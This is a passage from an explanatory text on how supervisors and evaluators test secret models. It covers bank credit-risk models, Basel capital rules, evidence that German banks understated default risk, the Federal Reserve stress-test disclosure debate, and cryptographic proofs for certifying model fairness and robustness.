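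The teams could generally find out which inputs mattered most, why a model rated a particular person as high risk, and what would change the prediction. Many used Shapley values, the method of dividing up influence described earlier. Many also trained a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original's answers. They also found odd behaviour, such as predicted risk levelling off for loans longer than ten years. Analysts suspected this was because the training data contained few such loans, but they had no way to confirm it.

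They had much less success working out how the banks had built the models. Dupont calls it "extremely difficult" to infer the type of algorithm from queries. Random forests were sometimes as hard to explain as more elaborate combinations, and the number of inputs mattered more than the type of model. When a model has hundreds of related inputs, it is hard to decide which to include in an explanation.

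The bank set a trap by training one of the two random forests in box B on data with too many defaulted loans from people who had no earlier trouble with their accounts. As a result, that model gave less weight to past incidents. The teams had the means to notice the difference, but nobody traced it to the training data in the time available.

The ACPR concluded that auditors of AI models need varied methods and the flexibility to change approach, particularly when they have only black-box access. Commercial tools could analyse every model quickly but treated a model with seven inputs much like one with hundreds. Teams that wrote their own software gave better-tailored explanations but couldn't cover all nine models. An earlier ACPR paper ranked explanations on four levels, from observing what a model does to proving that it works correctly. The top level requires a line-by-line review of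 the code and a full analysis of the data, which a bank can't do if it can only query a vendor's model.

The teams had two days, whereas a real audit could last months, so their failures are weak evidence of what queries could eventually reveal. The exercise is only mildly reassuring for vendors, because a competitor doesn't need to know what type of algorithm it is copying if a surrogate gives nearly the same answers, and surrogates were among the teams' favourite tools. The supervisor also told the teams not to assess the models' accuracy, and few teams took up an optional question about fairness.

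A bank with its own loan records has a better chance of catching the fault in box B. A model trained on too many defaults among people with clean records would overestimate the risk of lending to them. The bank could add up the predicted defaults for its borrowers with clean records and compare the total with the number who actually defaulted. This would reveal the error, though not necessarily its cause.

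## How do supervisors test the risk models that banks build themselves?

A bank wants to find the faults in a scoring model it licenses, but it has less reason to look hard for them in a model it builds to calculate its own capital requirement. Capital is money from shareholders that absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the public, and it usually costs a bank more than deposits or borrowing. A model that understates risk therefore saves the bank money every year, while the losses may come much later and fall partly on taxpayers.

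Supervisors have the legal power to inspect these models, so secrecy hampers them much less than it hampers a bank that has to judge a vendor's model under SR 26-2. The larger obstacle is the amount of material, since many banks run more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, according to *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021). Supervisors therefore compare the outputs of all the models and examine the inner workings of some.

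### What a low estimate is worth

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international capital standards. Under its first agreement, a bank that lent €100 to a company without collateral needed €8 of capital, whether the company was solid or close to bankruptcy. Banks could therefore earn more interest by lending to riskier companies without needing more capital. The second agreement, Basel II, took effect in Germany in 2007. It let banks with approved models use their own estimate of each borrower's probability of default (PD) over the next year.

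A public formula converts the PD into capital. For a loan to a company, Basel II required

capital per €1 lent = 1.06 × m × LGD × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + 3.09 × √R) / √(1 − R)) − PD]

LGD, or loss given default, is the share of the loan the bank loses if the borrower defaults. R measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together, and m adjusts for the length of the loan. Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. The term that begins with Φ is the default rate in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. The formula then subtracts the PD because a bank should cover ordinary losses from its interest income and reserves.

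The median probability of default (PD) in the German data that Behn and colleagues studied was 0.38%. In a one-in-a-thousand bad year, about 8.3% of borrowers with that PD would default. With a loss given default (LGD) of 45%, the bank would lose about €3.58 more than usual on every €100 lent. The adjustments for the length of the loan and the fixed factor of 1.06 raise the capital requirement to €5.19.

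| PD that the bank reports | Capital per €100 lent |
|---|---|
| 0.38% | €5.19 |
| 0.49% | €5.85 |
| 0.54% | €6.09 |
| None (the standard approach) | €8.00 |

A bank with €10 billion of such loans would need €90 million less capital if it reported a probability of default (PD) of 0.38% when the true figure was 0.54%. Anyone can check the formula, but only the bank knows how it arrived at the PD, so the supervisor has to test that step.

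### Counting the bad days

Trading offers the fastest check, because a bank learns every evening how much it made or lost. The bank's model produces a daily value-at-risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. If the value-at-risk is €10 million and the bank loses €12 million, the supervisor counts an exception. In the back-test that the Basel Committee introduced in 1996, the supervisor adds up the exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year. A sound model should have 2.5 of them on average. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

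P(k) = [250! / (k! × (250 − k)!)] × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

The bank's capital requirement for trading is roughly its average value-at-risk times a multiplier, and the multiplier rises with the number of exceptions. The last three columns of the table give the chance that a model falls in each zone, depending on how often losses really exceed its forecasts.

| Zone | Exceptions | Multiplier | Sound model (1% of days) | 2% of days | 3% of days |
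|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.4 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

A sound model almost never reaches the red zone, but it has about a one-in-nine chance of landing in the yellow one. A model with twice as many exceptions as it should have still has a 44% chance of a clean result. (Newer Basel rules use multipliers from 1.5 to 2, so the largest penalty still raises the requirement by a third.)

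The penalties don't quite cancel the gain from using a model that understates risk. If trading results follow a bell curve, a value-at-risk that is 12% too low produces exceptions on about 2% of days. With the chances in the table, the bank's average multiplier rises from 3.05 to 3.32, but it applies to a figure that is 12% smaller, so the bank needs about 4% less capital than an accurate model would require. A value-at-risk that is 19% too low also reduces required capital by about 4%. However, a supervisor can withdraw permission to use the model, so understating risk year after year would be a bigger gamble than these averages suggest.

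The count also doesn't reflect the size of each loss, so a daily loss of €11 million and one of €500 million each count as one exception. Exceptions tend to cluster when market conditions worsen, so a poor model can pass the test for several quiet years and then fail badly within a month.

This test threatens a developer's secrets about as little as any test can, because the supervisor needs only the forecast and the result. The bank has to record the forecast before it knows the result. The method works poorly for loans because a probability of default (PD) covers a whole year, so a supervisor gets one result a year instead of 250. Results from a few good years are also weak evidence of how the model would perform in a recession.

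### The same portfolio for every bank

Two banks' capital figures may differ because one holds riskier assets or because one has a more lenient model. A supervisor can tell which by having both banks run their models on the same assets. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, does this in a regular benchmarking exercise. The EBA describes a set of hypothetical trading portfolios of shares, bonds, options and similar instruments, and each bank with an approved model enters them into its own system. The bank first reports each portfolio's value, which shows whether it has understood the instructions, and then the risk figures from its model.

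Suppose nine banks report a value-at-risk between €0.9 million and €1.2 million for one portfolio, and a tenth reports €0.5 million. Since all ten have the same assets, the tenth bank's model must treat something differently, or somebody has entered a trade incorrectly. The supervisor asks the bank to explain. This method resembles Florida's use of notional houses, except that the supervisor also compares each model's results with those of competing models.

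To test banks' loan models, the European Banking Authority (EBA) has compared the probabilities of default that different banks assign to the same real borrowers. Invented borrowers would be less useful, because a bank's estimate often depends on years of dealings with a company. The EBA has also compared banks' estimates with later defaults.

The EBA publishes the spread of results without naming the banks, so rivals learn little about any one bank's model. But the comparison identifies a lenient model only if most of the others are stricter. If most banks underestimated the risk of the same kind of bond, a bank with a realistic model would be the outlier. A bank that learns how its results compare may also find it safer to move towards the middle than to defend an unusual but better method. EU law requires supervisors to act when a model clearly underestimates risk, but prohibits action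 that imposes a preferred method or encourages herd behaviour.

### Inspecting models on site

The European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014 and inherited hundreds of models that national authorities had approved. It then sent teams into the banks to check whether the models should keep that approval. These teams had white-box access and could question the developers.

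By the time the review ended in 2021, the ECB had carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and recorded more than 5,000 findings. It let the banks keep using the models on condition that they corrected the faults, and it limited the use of some models in the meantime. The review raised the banks' risk-weighted assets (their assets after adjustment for risk, on which capital requirements are based) by about €275 billion, or about 12% for the models under review. At the basic requirement of 8%, this increase required about €22 billion more capital.

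All of these models had already passed an approval process, so the number of faults is strong evidence that one approval isn't enough. However, the count of findings mixes missing paperwork with faults that change the results. The effect on capital is harder to interpret because supervisors often demand a safety margin where data are thin. Part of the €275 billion may therefore reflect caution and not a proven error.

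Close inspection may have a drawback too. Leitner and Yilmaz (2017), in *Regulating a Model*, analyse a bank that can produce several models and choose which to show the supervisor. Monitoring lets the supervisor discover the others, but a bank that expects to be monitored produces less information. If it suspects that its best risk model would raise its capital requirement, it may decide not to build it.

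### Were the approved models honest?

Behn and colleagues could compare loans within the same bank because German banks had to move their loans to the new rules in stages. Before a portfolio could move, the bank had to have used a model for it internally for at least three years, and the supervisor had to examine and approve the model. Every loan in the portfolio then moved permanently. Supervisors didn't have the staff to examine all the models at once, so the transfer took years. During that time, a bank reported a probability of default (PD) for loans in both groups, but the PD determined the capital requirement only for loans that had moved.

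The data came from Germany's credit register, which records loans of €1.5 million or more, for the years 2008 to 2012. Of 1,603 banks, only 45 applied to use their own models, but they made about half of the loans. The study compares these banks' estimates in this way:

log(PD) = firm-and-year effect + bank-and-year effect + δ × (1 if the PD sets capital, otherwise 0) + other loan features + error

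The firm-and-year effect restricts the comparison to banks that lent to the same company in the same year. These banks were all estimating the chance that this company would default, so they should have reached similar figures whatever the terms of their loans. The bank-and-year effect allows for some banks being generally more optimistic than others. The remaining difference, δ, is the effect of having capital at stake.

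Banks reported a probability of default 22 to 29% lower for the same company when that figure determined their capital requirement than when it did not. For a typical loan, a correct figure would have raised the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%.

Later defaults showed the same pattern. Where the PD determined capital requirements, the average PD was 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of the loans defaulted each year. Where it didn't, the average PD was 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% of the loans defaulted. The banks also charged higher interest on the first set of loans, an average of 8.8% compared with 7.9%. Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks knew these loans were risky and charged for that risk, but reported a lower risk to the supervisor. The interest rates are weaker evidence than the PDs, because the researchers had to work them out from repayments and company accounts, and could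 do so for only a small part of the sample.

The gap was widest for safe borrowers, where the banks had the most to gain. The capital formula is steepest for these borrowers, so a small reduction in a low probability of default (PD) lets a bank hold much less capital. The table divides the loans under the new rules into four equal groups.

| Reported PD | Actual defaults as a multiple of the reported PD | Capital per €100, from reported PDs | Capital per €100, from actual defaults |
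|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | almost 10 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

Banks that were short of capital, or that depended more on lending for their income, also reported lower PDs than other banks did for the same company. The largest banks understated PDs less than smaller banks with approved models, possibly because they had other ways to reduce their capital requirements.

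If the banks had used actual default rates instead of the default probabilities they reported, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. This figure should carry less weight than the comparison within companies because it uses defaults from only five years, one of which included a severe recession, whereas capital rules should work over a whole business cycle.

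### Other explanations for the German results

The unexpected recession does not fully explain why the banks underestimated defaults on loans with capital at stake. Their estimates for other loans were close to the actual default rate in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards, while their estimates for loans with capital at stake remained too low after the economy recovered.

A bank might also have started by moving the portfolios whose models happened to be too optimistic. The need for the supervisor's approval made this difficult, and Behn and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at loans that had already moved. They accept that early adoption of optimistic models could partly explain the pattern. If so, banks were still choosing models for their effect on capital, and the supervisor was approving them.

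The estimated probability of default (PD) on existing loans didn't change significantly when they moved to the new rules, so staff weren't going through the files and lowering the numbers. The problem was in new lending. PDs for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more than PDs for loans made in the year before it, and by about one point more in 2010. A loan officer who has heard that a company's best manager is leaving can choose whether to record it. If a bad mark makes the loan more expensive for the bank, loan officers may record fewer of these facts. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have an incentive to influence it. They write that their paper is not about fraud.

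This explanation is plausible, although the study can't observe what loan officers left out. It would also explain how the models got through approval. A supervisor who tested one on loans from before the reform would have seen it perform well, because loan officers didn't yet have a reason to hold back bad news. The approved models were also better than the others at identifying which borrowers would default. A scheme that tested only how well a model ranks borrowers, as the KS does, would have rated them highly and missed the error in the level of their estimates, which appeared after approval.

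The rules already required banks to validate approved models every year and correct them if the estimates didn't match actual defaults, but the understatement persisted through all five years of the study. Behn and colleagues report that three other groups of researchers have confirmed the findings in different settings.

The Basel Committee later responded by limiting what a bank can gain from its models. Under the final version of Basel III, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. If the standard approach requires €8 of capital per €100 lent, the bank needs at least €5.80 per €100 on average across its loans. This floor limits the gain from a faulty model even if the supervisor never finds the fault. But it also stops a bank whose loans really are safe from holding less capital than the floor requires, and a bank above the floor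 still has the same incentive to understate its risk.

### Should the test be secret as well?

In the US Federal Reserve's stress test, the supervisor builds the model and the banks want to know how it works. Since 2020, the Fed has used the test's projected fall in each large bank's capital to set its stress capital buffer, which the bank must hold on top of the minimum. If a bank's capital ratio would drop from 12% to 9%, its buffer is three percentage points plus an allowance for dividends. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, each percentage point means holding $5 billion of capital.

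For years the Federal Reserve published only a broad description of its models. In 2019 it began to release more about some equations and important variables, along with the models' projections for hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still withheld much of the detail. It was worried about how banks would use the information, not about competitors, since it had none. Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, said in 2016 that "Full disclosure would permit firms to game the system". Suppose the model projects a 5% loss on a certain kind of property loan in a recession, and a bank knows that 15% is more likely. If the bank can read the model, it can make more of those loans and collect the extra interest, and its capital buffer will hardly rise.

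The banks complained that they could prepare as carefully as possible and still get an unexpectedly bad result. Their complaint was reasonable, because a bank that can't predict its capital requirement may avoid sensible lending.

### A theory of when secrecy helps

Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, set these two dangers against each other. In their analysis a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, a value they call ω. The regulator has only a model's imperfect estimate of ω and passes the bank if that estimate is above a threshold. A bank that fails has to switch to the safe asset and also suffers a cost c, such as a fall in its share price. Under secrecy, the bank invests only if

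(chance of passing) × (gain if it passes) > (chance of failing) × c

In their paper's simple example, the safe asset always pays $1. The risky one pays $2 in normal times and ω in a crisis, and a crisis also causes damage L to society if the bank holds the risky asset. With a 20% chance of a crisis and L set at 3.5, the risky asset benefits society only if ω is at least 0.5, but the bank always prefers it.

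| Value in a crisis (ω) | Bank's gain | Society's gain | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.66 | −0.04 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | +0.06 | 80% |

The chances of passing in this example are invented. If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank invests in the bad asset (ω = 0.3) whenever the model overrates it enough to pass, which happens 30% of the time. If the estimate is secret and failure costs the bank 0.7, the expected payoff is −0.29 for the bad asset and 0.47 for the good one, so the bank invests only in the good one.

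If failing the test instead costs the bank 4, the good asset's expected payoff falls to −0.19 and the bank avoids it, although society would have gained. The regulator can fix this without revealing anything by making the test easier. If the good asset passes 95% of the time and the bad one 60%, the bank again invests only in the good one.

Leitner and Williams prove that a regulator who can set the threshold freely always does better with full secrecy than with full disclosure. The regulator may do better still by announcing only whether its estimate is above a certain level, which warns the bank off an asset that would probably fail. This helps most when the bank has a strong appetite for risk or doesn't much mind failing, because secrecy alone would then require an extremely hard test.

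The result changes if the regulator has to use one threshold for very different banks. An easy test that reassures a cautious bank also encourages a reckless one, and if the banks differ enough, full disclosure is better than secrecy. This exception may well matter for the Federal Reserve, which tested 32 banks in 2026, from regional lenders to global trading firms. But the Fed gives each bank its own buffer instead of a simple pass or fail, so the theory is an imperfect guide to whether it should choose disclosure or secrecy.

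### The lawsuit and the new rules

In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would revise the test. On 24 December, trade groups whose members include JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs sued the Federal Reserve anyway. They argued that the models and scenarios effectively set binding requirements, which American agencies normally have to publish for comment before imposing.

The Federal Reserve published its models for comment in October 2025, along with proposed changes to them and to how it designs scenarios. In February 2026 it decided to leave every bank's buffer unchanged until 2027, when it could use models that took the comments into account. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, said the delay would let the Fed correct any deficiencies the comments revealed, according to regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). Michael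 Barr, her predecessor, dissented, writing in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) that the comment process was already making the tests stagnate, since the banks would keep buffers based on outdated information about their risks.

On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve's board adopted the final stress test rules by six votes to one, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. A Chinese news report, 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, describes the rules as largely unchanged from the proposals. Every year the Fed will ask for comments on the scenarios and on any major change to the models. Banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks, and the one causing the larger loss will count. From 2028, a bank's buffer will depend on the average of its two latest test results.

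The Federal Reserve expects the changes to make capital requirements about half as volatile from year to year without materially altering their overall level. Averaging alone could achieve the first part. If xₜ is this year's result, then

this year's average − last year's average = (xₜ − xₜ₋₂) / 2

When results vary independently around a stable level, the typical change in this average is exactly half the typical change in a single result. But the average also responds more slowly, so if a bank suddenly takes on much more risk, only half of the increase reaches its buffer in the first year.

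Bowman argued that openness would make the public more confident that the test properly reflects the risks banks take. The banks' trade groups said it would make the test more accurate and help banks plan. A bank that knows its own loans better than the Federal Reserve does can point out where a model is wrong, but only if it can see the model. Leitner and Williams's theory leaves this benefit out, because it treats the quality of the regulator's model as fixed.

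### Barr's objections

Barr cast the only dissenting vote. His fullest argument, which concerns the proposals, is in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). He expects the comments to work as a "one-way ratchet" because banks will object to every part of a model that raises their requirements and keep quiet about the parts that underestimate risk. Over many years, even accurate comments could steadily weaken the test. This danger is real because few people outside the banks have both the expertise and the motive to argue for higher projected losses.

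He also expects banks to game the test. They could move into assets whose risk the models understate, or buy hedges that reduce their losses in the test but could not be kept in place during a real crisis. If all banks see the same model, they may crowd into the same assets and create a new systemic risk. Leitner and Williams point out that even the hypothetical loan portfolios published under the earlier policy could have this effect, since a bank can be more certain how the test will treat a portfolio that the regulator has already used as an example.

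Barr estimated that the proposed models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised the banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, equivalent to some $115 billion of capital. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely on the industry's own estimates of income and expenses. That would give the banks a reason to be optimistic, much as the German banks had been about their borrowers. However, the $115 billion is the effect of making the models milder, not of publishing them, since the Federal Reserve could have published stricter ones.

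The June 2026 stress test results don't settle the dispute. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since 2020. But the Federal Reserve's *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Introduction* (2026) describes the models as largely unchanged, and Barr had already described the proposed scenario as mild by past standards. A milder scenario would produce a smaller fall even if no bank had changed anything.

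Better evidence should come from the banks' balance sheets over the next few years. If Barr is right, banks will hold more of the assets for which the published models project unusually low losses, and those assets will do worse than projected when conditions deteriorate. Researchers could compare them with similar assets for which the models project higher losses, and with the holdings of banks too small to take the test. By then it would be too late to make the published models secret again, so the Federal Reserve could only replace them.

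Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, would stop using the test to set capital requirements. He wants supervisors to use it flexibly, to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions, according to 鲍. A bank would gain much less from gaming a test that didn't determine its capital buffer, so supervisors could change the scenarios freely. But they would need another way to set the buffer, and would have to persuade banks to act on bad results that didn't automatically raise it.

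## Can a developer prove a test result without showing the model?

Bank supervisors can inspect a secret model because the law gives them that power. Cryptography may let an evaluator test a model without inspecting it at all. Segal, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data*, designed a scheme in which a regulator certifies a model that it never sees, and every user can check that the certified model is the one answering. For the invented lender it would work like this:

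1. The regulator publishes a key that lets anyone recognise its digital signature.
2. The regulator supplies a file of test applicants and the lender supplies its scorecard. Their computers run the scorecard on the file together, using a method that shows neither side the other's data.
3. The regulator learns whether the model passed. It also gets a hash of the model, a short string of characters calculated from the weights, which would come out differently if any weight changed.
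4. If the model passed, the regulator signs the hash along with the definition of fairness and the limit that it applied. The signature is the certificate.
5. When somebody applies for a loan, her computer and the lender's work out the decision together, again without showing each other their data, and recompute the hash. She accepts the decision only if the regulator has signed that hash.

A lender that switched models after the test would have to forge the signature or find another model with the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do either. An ordinary black-box audit can't rule out such a switch.

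The regulator still needs as many test applicants as in any other audit. Segal and colleagues require, for each group,

applicants ≥ 2 / (limit − measured gap)² × ln(2 × groups × outcomes / δ)

where δ is the accepted chance of a wrong certificate. With a limit of 5 percentage points, a measured gap of 3, two groups, two outcomes and a δ of 5%, that is about 25,400 applicants per group. In their experiments, a model that guessed people's gender from photographs had error rates only 1.2 points apart for Black and white faces. It still failed a 5-point limit, because the test file contained too few faces.

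The certification test takes one joint computation per test applicant. After certification, recomputing the hash adds about 25% overhead to each decision, and the method is already far slower than running the model normally. The scheme also hides the applicant's data from the lender, which may suit a medical service but not a lender that wants to verify the applicant's income. A lender would do better to make the decision in the ordinary way and attach a proof that it used the certified model. Segal and colleagues dismissed that option in 2020 because it required too much computation, but it now requires much less.

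### Commitments and secure computation

A commitment fixes a model in advance without revealing it. The developer feeds the weights and a secret random number into a public formula and publishes the result. The commitment has to be hiding, so that nobody can work out the weights from it, and binding, so that the developer can't later claim to have committed to different ones.

The random number matters a great deal for a scorecard, because a computer could otherwise guess the weights. Segal and colleagues let the regulator and users see a plain hash, assuming that a model has too many possible weights for anyone to guess. But the invented scorecard has only four numbers. If each could plausibly take 1,000 values, there are a trillion possible scorecards, and a computer testing a billion a second could check them all against the hash in about 17 minutes. With a commitment, each guess would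 also have to include the right random number, which makes the search hopeless.

Secure computation, the method behind the joint test, lets two parties calculate a result from data they keep secret from each other. One way is to split every secret number into random shares. Suppose numbers run from 0 to 99 and then start again, so that 105 counts as 5. The lender splits its secret 5 into 83 and 22, keeps the 83 and sends the regulator the 22. The regulator splits its secret 7 into 40 and 67, sends the lender the 40 and keeps the 67. Neither side learns anything from the share it receives, because that share is a random number.

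The lender now adds its two shares and gets 123, which counts as 23, while the regulator gets 89. Together these make 112, which counts as 12, the sum of the two secrets. The parties can also multiply, though this takes extra messages, and with both operations they can run any program. The method is slow because each small step of the program requires work by two computers and often a message between them.

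Secure computation hides everything except the result, but the result may still reveal a secret. For example, if a regulator and a lender add their private numbers, a regulator that entered 7 and sees a total of 12 can work out that the lender entered 5. A fairness test should therefore reveal only a single pass or fail for thousands of applicants, or at most the overall gap.

### One proof for the scorecard

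A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A developer can always prove a true statement this way, and has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof of a false one. The developer does the heavy computation alone, and the evaluator only checks the proof.

Suppose the lender has committed to its scorecard and wants to prove that the refused applicant's log-odds are −0.2. Multiplying the formula by 100 and writing the debt-to-income ratio in per cent avoids decimals. The secret numbers are then −100 (the constant), 5, −4 and −60. The application is 1, 60, 40 and 1, where the first 1 multiplies the constant. The score is −20.

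1. The lender picks four random numbers as masks, say 731, 418, 260 and 947, and commits to them. It also announces the score that the applicant would get if the masks were the weights, which is 37,158.
2. The evaluator picks a random number, the challenge, say 7.
3. The lender multiplies each secret number by 7, adds the mask, and sends the four answers: 31, 453, 232 and 527.
4. The evaluator scores the applicant with these answers as the weights and gets 37,018. This should equal 37,158 + 7 × (−20), and it does.

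The evaluator also has to check that the lender calculated the answers from the numbers it committed to. Some commitments make this easy because they can be added together. Combining the commitment to the masks with seven copies of the commitment to the weights gives a commitment to the correct answers, and the lender can't open it to any other answers.

A lender that falsely claimed a score of 0 would have to announce a false figure in step 1 to make the sums agree in step 4. The figure that works depends on the challenge, which the evaluator hasn't chosen yet. If challenges ran only from 1 to 10, the lender could guess right one time in ten, so real proofs use a range so large that a correct guess is extremely unlikely. They also use very large masks and numbers that wrap round, like the 0 to 99 above, so that the answers reveal nothing about the weights.

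The proof reveals nothing about the weights, but the statement it proves might. An evaluator who received proven scores for four suitable applications could work out the whole formula, just as they could from ordinary queries. A certificate therefore needs to prove a statement that reveals less.

| | Proof of one score | Proof for a fairness certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The application, its score, the commitment, the form of the model | The test applications, the limit, the commitment, the form of the model |
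| Hidden | The weights | The weights, every score and every decision |
| Proved | The committed weights give this application this score | The approval rates of the two groups in the file differ by no more than 5 points |

With 1,476 applicants from each group, the certificate's proof has to cover 8,856 multiplications of a weight by an input and 2,952 comparisons with the cut-off. The comparisons take more computation, because these proof systems directly handle only addition and multiplication. The developer can also calculate the challenge by hashing its own earlier messages, since it can't predict or control the result. Nobody then has to be online to send a challenge, and anyone can check the proof later.

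### Proofs of fairness

Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, give each customer a personal proof along with the decision. They measure fairness at her application x* by the largest ε for which

‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε implies f(x) = f(x*)

The distance ignores sensitive inputs such as sex, so no application within ε of hers would get a different decision, whatever sex it stated. This amounts to certifying robustness for every value of the sensitive inputs. On the German credit data, a proof took 1.17 minutes on average to make and seconds to check, and its size was 43.5 kilobytes. But the networks were tiny, with at most ten neurons in two hidden layers, and the preparatory work grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

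The measure has a drawback for lending. The invented scorecard doesn't use sex or race, so its ε is the distance to the cut-off, about 0.16 standard deviations for the refused applicant. An applicant very close to the cut-off would get a "fairness" of almost zero, even from a model that treats both sexes identically. A model that used zip codes as a stand-in for race could also get high values for most people.

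*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper limit on the gap between a model's results for different groups, without running the model on individual applicants. The limit is calculated from the model's weights and summary statistics, such as the difference between men's and women's average incomes. The table shows the results for six models that use census data to predict whether a person has a high income.

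| Model | Actual gap between men and women | Proven upper limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 0.192 | 10.32 | 83.2% |
| Logistic regression, fairer | 0.074 | 8.87 | 82.2% |
| Logistic regression, fairest | 0.048 | 1.17 | 78.8% |
| Neural network, ordinary | 0.138 | 98.37 | 80.5% |
| Neural network, fairer | 0.095 | 56.99 | 78.8% |
| Neural network, fairest | 0.007 | 54.79 | 79.7% |

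A gap between two rates can't exceed 1, so none of these limits guarantees anything. Zhang and colleagues offer the figure as a score for comparing models of the same design on the same statistics. It is crude even for that, because the last two networks have nearly the same score although one network's gap is about 14 times the other's.

The method's advantage is speed. On a laptop, Zhang and colleagues proved the score of a logistic regression in 3 to 6 milliseconds and the score of a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. They estimate that an earlier system would need 115 days to prove the answers of a network of about that size on 7,600 cases.

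A lender with a scorecard doesn't need the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues also timed the plain method, which took 5.4 seconds to prove the regression's answers for all 45,222 people in the census file. This proves the gap itself for those people, which is far more useful to a regulator than a score, even though a computer can prove the score a thousand times faster.

The plain method is still impractical for large language models. Zhang and colleagues report that another system takes up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a fairness test with 2,952 queries would take about a month, unless the developer used many machines at once.

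### Proofs of robustness

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, August 2026) made much larger robustness proofs practical with a system called PANDA. Like interval bound propagation, PANDA bounds the output of one layer after another. It bounds each neuron's response with a straight line above it and another below. Finding good lines takes a long search, so the developer searches outside the proof and proves only that the lines are valid.

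A valid upper line has to stay above the neuron's response curve over a whole interval, which contains infinitely many points. For the common S-shaped curves, Zhong and colleagues show that checking four points is enough: the two ends of the interval and the two points where the curve is as steep as the line.

The PANDA tests used networks with up to 2.9 million parameters that read handwritten digits. Each proof took about four to six minutes to make and 10 to 14 seconds to check. PANDA confirmed every robustness claim that the same method confirms when the model isn't kept secret. On a small network from the FairProof study, PANDA took about half as long as FairProof.

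These times are for a version without the step that makes the proofs zero-knowledge. Zhong and colleagues expect that step to increase the times by only a small factor, but they haven't measured it. The proof also covers a copy of the model with rounded weights, and it discloses how many layers and neurons the network has. Each proof covers one input, so testing 1,000 applicants on the largest network would take at least 63 hours on one processor core.

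| Proof | Model | Time to make | Time to check | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues, one customer | up to 10 neurons | 1.17 minutes | seconds | 43.5 KB |
| Zhang and colleagues, plain test on 45,222 people | logistic regression | 5.4 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 168 MB |
| Zhang and colleagues, fairness score | logistic regression | 0.003 seconds | 0.001 seconds | 1.6 MB |
| Zhang and colleagues, fairness score | 47 million parameters | 5.7 minutes | 16 seconds | 1.2 GB |
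| Zhong and colleagues, one input | 2.9 million parameters | 3.8 minutes | 10 seconds | 17 MB |

The researchers used different computers, so small differences between the rows mean little.

### Letting the developer do most of the work

Sometimes secrecy is less of a problem than the work of judging the model's answers. If a lender used a language model to write its refusal letters, an expert would have to read each letter in the test sample to decide whether its reasons were correct. Using Hoeffding's inequality, the expert would need to read 4,612 letters to estimate the share of wrong ones to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence.

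*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies how an evaluator can pass most of this work to a developer it doesn't trust. In the simplest version, the evaluator chooses the 4,612 cases, the lender's experts judge every letter and report the results, and the evaluator's own expert rechecks 150 letters at random. To shift the result by 2 percentage points, the lender would have to misreport 2% of the letters. The chance that the 150 checks miss every false report is 0.98^150, or about 5%.

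In general, the evaluator's share of the judging grows with 1/g instead of 1/g², where g is the margin of error. Halving the margin therefore doubles the evaluator's judging instead of quadrupling it. But the evaluator still needs about 1/g² fresh real-life cases, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no such protocol can avoid this in general. If both sides can instead generate artificial cases from an agreed random seed, the evaluator needs only about 1/g cases, but the result then describes the artificial cases, which may not resemble real customers.

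Experts may also disagree honestly about a letter, so a single mismatch doesn't prove that the lender cheated. Couteau and colleagues have a protocol for this too. If the two sides' judgements differ on average by κ, the evaluator's work grows from 1/g to g/(g − 2κ)². With a margin g of 2 points and disagreement on 0.5% of letters, the work quadruples. If they disagree on 1% or more, the method gives no guarantee at that margin.

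These protocols don't hide the model, because both sides query it. They would suit an evaluator that already has black-box access but can't afford enough experts. A developer could combine them with a commitment to show that it didn't change the model during the test.

### Running the test inside a sealed processor

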